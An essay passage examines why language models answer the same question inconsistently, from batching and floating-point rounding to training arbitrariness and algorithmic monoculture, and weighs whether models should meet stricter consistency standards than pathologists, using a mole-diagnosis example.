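When a model answers the same question differently, the main cause is usually that the software deliberately picks each word partly at random, so two runs can diverge at any point. Setting the temperature to 0 turns this off, which should make every run identical. In practice, runs often still differ because computers round numbers, and the result then depends on the order in which they add them, which can vary between runs.

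Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, the first sum, 1.004, rounds to 1.00, and adding the last number gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total of 1.008 rounds to 1.01.

Companies that run language models process many users' requests together in batches. The size of a batch depends on how many people are using the service at that moment, and it can change the order in which numbers are added. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which of two nearly tied words the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. Thinking Machines Lab, in work quoted by Willison (2025), argued that varying batch size is the main reason identical requests get different answers at a temperature of 0.

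Different hardware can have the same effect. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that results varied with the type and number of processors, but that storing numbers in 32 bits instead of the usual 16 nearly eliminated the variation. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that keeping the order of addition the same for every batch size can make repeated outputs identical. Users of commercial models usually can't make either change. Andrews and Sarkar could not even set the temperature for the GPT-5.6 and Claude models they tested.

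The model may also change. In the engineering study, Claude Opus 5 scored 23, 26 and 29 out of 30 on one test, then 12 about a day later. The model name and prompts were the same, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the company had altered the model or its results varied that much anyway.

Removing all of this variation would satisfy only the first of the three demands. If a model is nearly tied between "melanoma" and "benign", a fixed order of addition makes it always give the same answer to the same request. But the evidence for that answer is no stronger, and the surgeon can no longer discover the near tie by asking again.

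### What averaging repairs

Another option is to ask several times and combine the answers. Suppose a model's probabilities for a case have a lasting error of b, plus random variation between runs with a standard deviation of s. If the runs vary independently, the expected squared error of an average over n runs is

b² + s² / n

Averaging more runs reduces only the second term. If b is 10 percentage points and s is 15, a single answer is typically off by about 18 points and an average of ten by about 11. More runs would bring the typical error closer to 10 points, but not below it.

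The same is true of verdicts. Suppose a model classifies our mole as melanoma in 60% of its runs. A majority vote of 11 runs will come out as melanoma about 75% of the time, and a vote of 101 runs about 98% of the time. More runs make the vote a more reliable guide to the model's most common answer, but if the mole is benign, they also make the vote more likely to be wrong.

In Yagubyan's study, a single run matched the majority answer from 50 runs 87% of the time. Reaching 95% took 11 runs on average, and on the least stable tasks even 50 runs were not enough. Those are presumably the close cases, where a surgeon would most want a consistent answer.

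Averaging can also improve accuracy a little. Haldar and Hockenmaier had three open models check whether summaries were faithful to their source articles, and compared the verdicts with human labels. The scores below give equal weight to faithful and unfaithful summaries.

| Model | One run | Majority of three runs | Random choice of words switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
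| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Turning off random word choice made the models give the same answers when rerun, but left them slightly less accurate than a typical single run. Voting raised accuracy by one to three points, probably because it canceled some occasional mistakes.

Averaging a model's answers does little to remove a contradiction that persists across them. It barely helped GPT-OSS-120B, whose answers hardly varied. In Potash's test, averaging over different wordings could remove much of GLM's inconsistency but not much of Gemini's. Combining different models may help more. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) found that when the safety policy was reworded, different AI judges changed their verdicts on mostly different items. A majority vote among several judges should therefore change less often, but it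 would still repeat any mistake that most of them share.

Averaging over many cases can also hide inconsistency in individual verdicts. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared two models' answers to 50 prompts, ten times each at a temperature of 0. The same model won overall in all ten rounds, but the verdict changed at least once on 10 of the 50 prompts. A developer choosing between two models could rely on the overall result, but a patient whose mole was one of the inconsistent cases could get a different diagnosis depending on when the hospital sent the request.

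## Whether models should be held to a stricter standard than people

When pathologists in the American skin study reread a slide months later, they put it in a different class a third of the time. Hospitals tolerate this, but many people would want to stop using an AI model that did the same.

Supporters of a stricter standard might argue that a model should vary less than a person, for three reasons. If two identical slides get different verdicts, either one verdict is wrong or the hospital has treated one of the patients unfairly. Pathologists can't help varying, but a developer can easily stop a model from doing so. A model that reads slides for hundreds of hospitals also affects far more patients than any pathologist does.

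Each step of this argument is partly right, but together they support a narrower standard than "always give the same verdict".

### What consistency is worth

Variation is only one source of error. As with a model's repeated answers, a reader's error combines a lasting bias with noise, measured here as a standard deviation:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose a model and an expert each estimate the thickness of a melanoma in tenths of a millimeter. The model always guesses 2 too high, so its mean squared error is 2² + 0² = 4. The expert is right on average, but their estimates have a standard deviation of 3, so their mean squared error is 0² + 3² = 9. A patient who gets only one estimate is better off with the model.

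If nine such experts err independently, averaging their estimates cuts the noise from 3 to 1, so the panel's error is 1. Averaging just three of them gives an error of 3, which is still lower than the model's. The consistent model is therefore more accurate than any one of these experts but less accurate than the average of a small group.

Experts don't err independently. If the correlation between any two experts' errors is ρ, the panel of nine has an error of 1 + 8ρ, which is lower than the model's as long as ρ is below 0.375. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. At those values the panel's error would be between 1.8 and 3.4, still lower than the model's.

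A panel of AI models might not be much more accurate than a single model. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old, to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. If nine readers each had a noise of 3 and their errors were that correlated, their average would have a squared error of about 7.2, compared with 9 for one reader.

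The comparison with people is rough. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) points out that models will agree more than chance predicts if they all get easy questions right and hard ones wrong, even if nothing else connects them. Spiro's measure has a similar weakness. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they chose that answer independently. The human range also comes from earlier work on other questions. Still, the gap is large, and a second AI model is probably a weaker second opinion than a second pathologist.

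Asking the same model again helps even less. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of one model had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of these ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy working alone (70.2%).

There is a good argument for holding models to a stricter standard of consistency than people, at least when the same model gets the same question twice. Variation among people is useful because they notice different things, and a panel can combine what they noticed. A model's variation between runs has little of this benefit, so developers lose little by removing it.

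Variation might also be unfair even when neither verdict is clearly wrong. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) doubt that an isolated arbitrary decision usually wrongs anyone. Their example is a manager who interviews only candidates with purple shoelaces. They argue that this is foolish but that applicants have no general right to a sensible employer. They make an exception where people have other rights that rule out arbitrary treatment, as defendants do in criminal court. Patients presumably have a right to competent care, so the complaint of unfairness seems justified in the case of the mole.

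### Accidents of training

The second step in the argument, that a model's variation is easy to remove, is roughly true of variation between runs if the developer controls the software and hardware. But even when a model gives the same answer every time, that answer can still be the result of chance.

In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained 100 simple statistical models to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Each model learned from a different random sample of the same records, taken from the US data set COMPAS. All 100 models predicted that one defendant would reoffend, but they split evenly on another. Each model always gave the same answer for the second defendant, so a test that repeated the question would have found nothing wrong. But that answer depended on which records were in the model's sample.

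To measure this, Cooper and colleagues calculate how often two models trained on different samples agree about a person. If B models split into groups of B₀ and B₁, the agreement is

1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

Ten models that split six to four score 1 − 48/90, or 47%, which is also how often two of our ten pathologists agree about the mole. With many models, the score runs from about 50% to 100%. (Cooper and colleagues call it "self-consistency", but it compares different models, not one model with itself.)

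With random forests, which combine many decision trees, the score was below 70% for about half of the people in the COMPAS test data. For nearly a quarter, it was close to 50%, so the prediction was essentially a coin toss.

A majority vote among the models doesn't solve this, because a vote of 51 to 50 still produces a confident-looking answer. Cooper and colleagues propose that the system abstain when agreement falls below a threshold. They mostly require a 75% chance that two randomly chosen models agree, which means about 85 of 100 must give the same answer. When random forests predicted income from census records, they were wrong on nearly 40% of the cases this rule set aside and 8% of the rest. A typical single model was wrong on 17% of all cases.

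The drawback is that the system may answer far fewer questions. On COMPAS, it would decline almost half the cases. High agreement also doesn't show that a prediction is right, just as a model repeating its own answer doesn't show that the answer is right.

The method also takes too much computing for large models. Cooper and colleagues trained several million small models in about ten hours of computing, but no developer could retrain a leading language model even a hundred times to see which of its verdicts change. In *Systemizing Multiplicity*, a review of 80 papers on equally good models that disagree, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) also warn that training several models can be expensive.

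So the second premise is true of variation between runs and mostly false of variation between trainings. If a standard covers only variation between runs, developers can meet it by making the software give identical answers to repeated requests. The patient would then get the same verdict on the mole each time, and nobody would know that training the model again might have reversed it.

### One model at every hospital

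The third step was that a model judges far more cases than any expert. This makes its mistakes matter more, but it doesn't show that consistency is the best remedy. Random errors fall on different patients, some of whom will discover the mistake when they ask again, while consistent errors give the same kind of patient the wrong answer at every hospital that uses the model.

Suppose each pathologist misses 30% of melanomas, independently of the others, and a model misses 10%. For a patient who gets one reading, the model is much better. But if the patient gets a second opinion, two pathologists will both miss the melanoma only 9% of the time, and three will all miss it 2.7% of the time. If all the hospitals use the model, the patient gets the same opinion at each one, so the chance of a miss stays at 10%. More readings also mean more false alarms, and real pathologists share some mistakes,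 so the example exaggerates the advantage of asking several people.

Different models can cause the same problem if developers build them from the same parts. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures this by comparing how often every system fails the same person with how often that would happen by chance. If two employers each reject 20% of applicants independently, both will reject 4% of applicants. If they use the same algorithm, both will reject the same 20%, five times as many. In experiments on three data sets, sharing training data reliably made systems fail the same people. Building systems on the same large general-purpose model had mixed effects, depending on how the researchers adapted it to each task.

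A shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of decisions even when it is more accurate than the people it replaces. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this for two firms that each hire one person. Each firm can use its own staff's ranking of the candidates or a more accurate algorithm available to both. The firms then choose in random order, and each hires its highest-ranked remaining candidate.

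In a simplified example of how this can happen, one outstanding candidate competes with many ordinary ones. A firm's own staff recognize her 50% of the time, and the algorithm does so 70% of the time. When they don't, they rank her so low that nobody hires her.

| | Firm 1's chance of hiring her | Chance that either firm hires her |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms use their own staff | 37.5% | 75% |
| Firm 1 uses the algorithm, Firm 2 its staff | 52.5% | 85% |
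| Firm 1 uses its staff, Firm 2 the algorithm | 32.5% | 85% |
| Both firms use the algorithm | 35% | 70% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it, and each ends up with a 35% chance of hiring her instead of 37.5%. The algorithm is better than either firm's staff, but the firms do better with two independent assessments than when both rely on the algorithm's.

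Raghavan has since co-written the most thorough reply to such worries, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). The paper first rejects the claim that a shared algorithm shuts more people out. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people will be left without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. With a shared algorithm, someone the first firm rejects may be next on the second firm's list. And when firms use different algorithms, a candidate whom all of them rank second can still end up without a job.

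Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of independent information more seriously, but note that human errors are correlated too. Hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents. Firms also have a reason to look for information that their competitors lack, which limits the loss. If firms are free to choose their methods, the total quality of the people they hire should be at least half of the best possible. That guarantee is not very reassuring, although they say the loss is usually much smaller than half.

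Their best reply is that one algorithm can combine many judgments. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, they compared an ordinary single algorithm, a separate algorithm for each firm, and a shared algorithm that averaged all the firms' estimates. The shared average did best, the separate algorithms came a close second, and the ordinary single algorithm came last. With separate algorithms, each hiring decision uses only part of what the firms collectively know, while the shared average uses all of it for every decision.

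The thickness example works the same way. A model that always reported the average of nine independent experts would have an error of 1 and be consistent. A model can therefore be consistent and still as accurate as a panel, as long as independent judgments go into it. But experts still have to make those judgments. Hedden and Raghavan concede that collecting every hiring manager's opinion might defeat the purpose of using an algorithm, and the same is true of having nine pathologists read every slide.

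They think the strongest objection may be a lack of exploration. An algorithm that always recommends whatever looks best may never discover that it has underrated an alternative. In their simulations, separate algorithms usually learned more than an ordinary shared one, though a pooled algorithm again did well. Similarly, in medicine, if every hospital follows one model and removes a certain kind of mole, nobody will find out that such moles are harmless.

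Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine to future work, and their reply about exclusion doesn't carry over to it. That reply relies on the number of jobs being roughly fixed, so that rejecting one candidate leaves an opening for another. But a model that misses one patient's melanoma doesn't become more likely to find another's. Diagnosis is more like their example of film awards, where every jury can choose the same actor. They accept that a shared ranking would exclude more people in that case.

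### When a lottery is fair

If the harm comes from treating the same people badly everywhere, one solution is to vary the decisions on purpose, for example by adding some randomness to the algorithm. Creel and Hellman recommend this because they object less to arbitrary decisions than to the same arbitrary decision at every company.

In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) develop the idea for goods that can't go to everyone who deserves them. Suppose two patients need the only available kidney, and one has a 51% chance of surviving with it and the other 49%. An algorithm that always picks the higher number gives the second patient no chance of getting it. Following the philosopher John Broome, Jain, Creel and Wilson argue that the second patient has nearly as strong a claim and should have nearly as good a chance,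 which a lottery weighted by the strength of the claims would provide.

If the chances of survival were 99% and 1%, however, the same lottery would occasionally give the kidney to someone it would almost certainly not save. The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that this would be very unfair. Jain and colleagues therefore suggest giving part of the supply to the people with the strongest claims and holding a lottery only among those near the cutoff. They tested this on Swiss records, imagining a job program with places for a quarter of the unemployed, meant for those who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. Drawing lots for half the places reduced the share that went to such people by only 0.8%.

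Another version uses the chance differences between trained models that Cooper and colleagues describe. Jain and colleagues trained 11 models on different samples. Anyone selected by all 11 got a place, and everyone else entered a lottery, with chances that depended on how many models had selected them. The outcome for a person selected by six models would no longer depend on which model the developer happened to keep.

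Hedden and Raghavan question the principle. They point out that Broome gives no real argument for sometimes giving the good to someone with a weaker claim, and suggest that fairness may simply require giving it to whoever has the strongest claim.

The public doesn't seem to like such lotteries either. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (Meyer, Kim and colleagues, 2024) asked 358 Americans what to do when two equally good models disagree, in situations ranging from airline upgrades to tumor detection. They repeatedly chose between two solutions, picking a human expert 79.5% of the times that option was offered and a random decision only 27.9% of the times it was. They also disliked keeping the first model's answer, but less than they disliked randomizing.

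Meyer and colleagues note that this is a little strange, because someone who faces the decision only once can't foresee the result in either case. Perhaps people think a fixed model is more accountable. The situations were hypothetical, and an unpopular procedure can still be fair. In the mole example, the popular solution is also a kind of lottery, since the patient's diagnosis would depend on which of the ten pathologists was on duty.

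The argument for lotteries doesn't justify a model that changes its diagnosis from one run to the next. Jain and colleagues limit their proposal to scarce goods and say that randomizing verdicts in criminal trials would be unfair, because a court must judge each defendant separately. The same seems true of diagnosis, since a patient with a benign mole has no claim to a chance of being diagnosed with melanoma. A lottery might be fair if two patients at equal risk needed the last operating slot of the week, but the hospital should design it openly. Jain and colleagues reject ordinary human inconsistency as a substitute for a designed lottery because it doesn't give people chances that match their claims, and a model's accidental variation has the same fault.

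### A stable account of the split

Perhaps the stricter standard should apply to a model's description of the disagreement rather than to its verdict. A model that outputs "melanoma" in 60% of its runs and "benign" in the rest is inconsistent. It could convey the same 60% figure consistently by reporting a 60% chance of melanoma in every run.

The difference matters to the patient. If 60% is the correct probability, a surgeon who receives it can always act on the more likely diagnosis and be right 60% of the time. The varying model is right only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, and each patient hears one unqualified answer. Creel and Hellman call algorithms with deliberate randomness "reproducible at a higher level of abstraction" because the same rule produces their differing results, but a patient who gets one random result can't see that rule.

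This standard also handles some accidents of training better. Suppose five retrained models give the mole a 47%, 49%, 51%, 52% and 53% chance of being melanoma, and five others give it 5%, 20%, 75%, 85% and 95%. If each model had to name the likelier diagnosis, both groups would split three to two and score 40% on the agreement measure. Comparing the probabilities instead would show that the first five models all rate the case as close to a toss-up, while the second five differ widely.

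Existing models may not meet such a standard. Meyer and colleagues cite research on three data sets in which risk scores from equally good models varied by more than 10% for 82% to 100% of cases. Besides being stable, the probabilities would have to be accurate, and the model would have to specify what each number means. If it reported the opinion share once and its own credence the next time, it could give 60% and then 9% even though its credence hadn't changed.

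The surgeon still has to operate or send the patient home. A stable probability usually leads to a stable decision once the patient has decided how bad each mistake would be. If a missed melanoma is five times as bad as a needless operation, surgery is the better choice above about 17%, so an estimate that drifts between 55% and 65% doesn't affect the decision, but one that drifts between 16% and 18% can change it. If the true probability is 17%, the expected harm is equivalent to 0.83 needless operations if the surgeon operates and 0.85 if not, so an inconsistent choice does almost no extra harm on average. Yet two patients with identical slides and preferences could get different treatment, and one might reasonably complain.

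A fixed rule for close cases would prevent this. Courts have one, the burden of proof, which determines who should lose when the evidence is evenly balanced. Such a rule is public, unlike an accident of training, and people can argue about whether it is fair. A hospital could adopt one too, by deciding to operate whenever the estimate is within a few points of the threshold. But if the patient has no preference about which mistake is worse, someone else has to set the threshold. At every hospital that uses the model, that choice will decide cases on which the best pathologists disagree.
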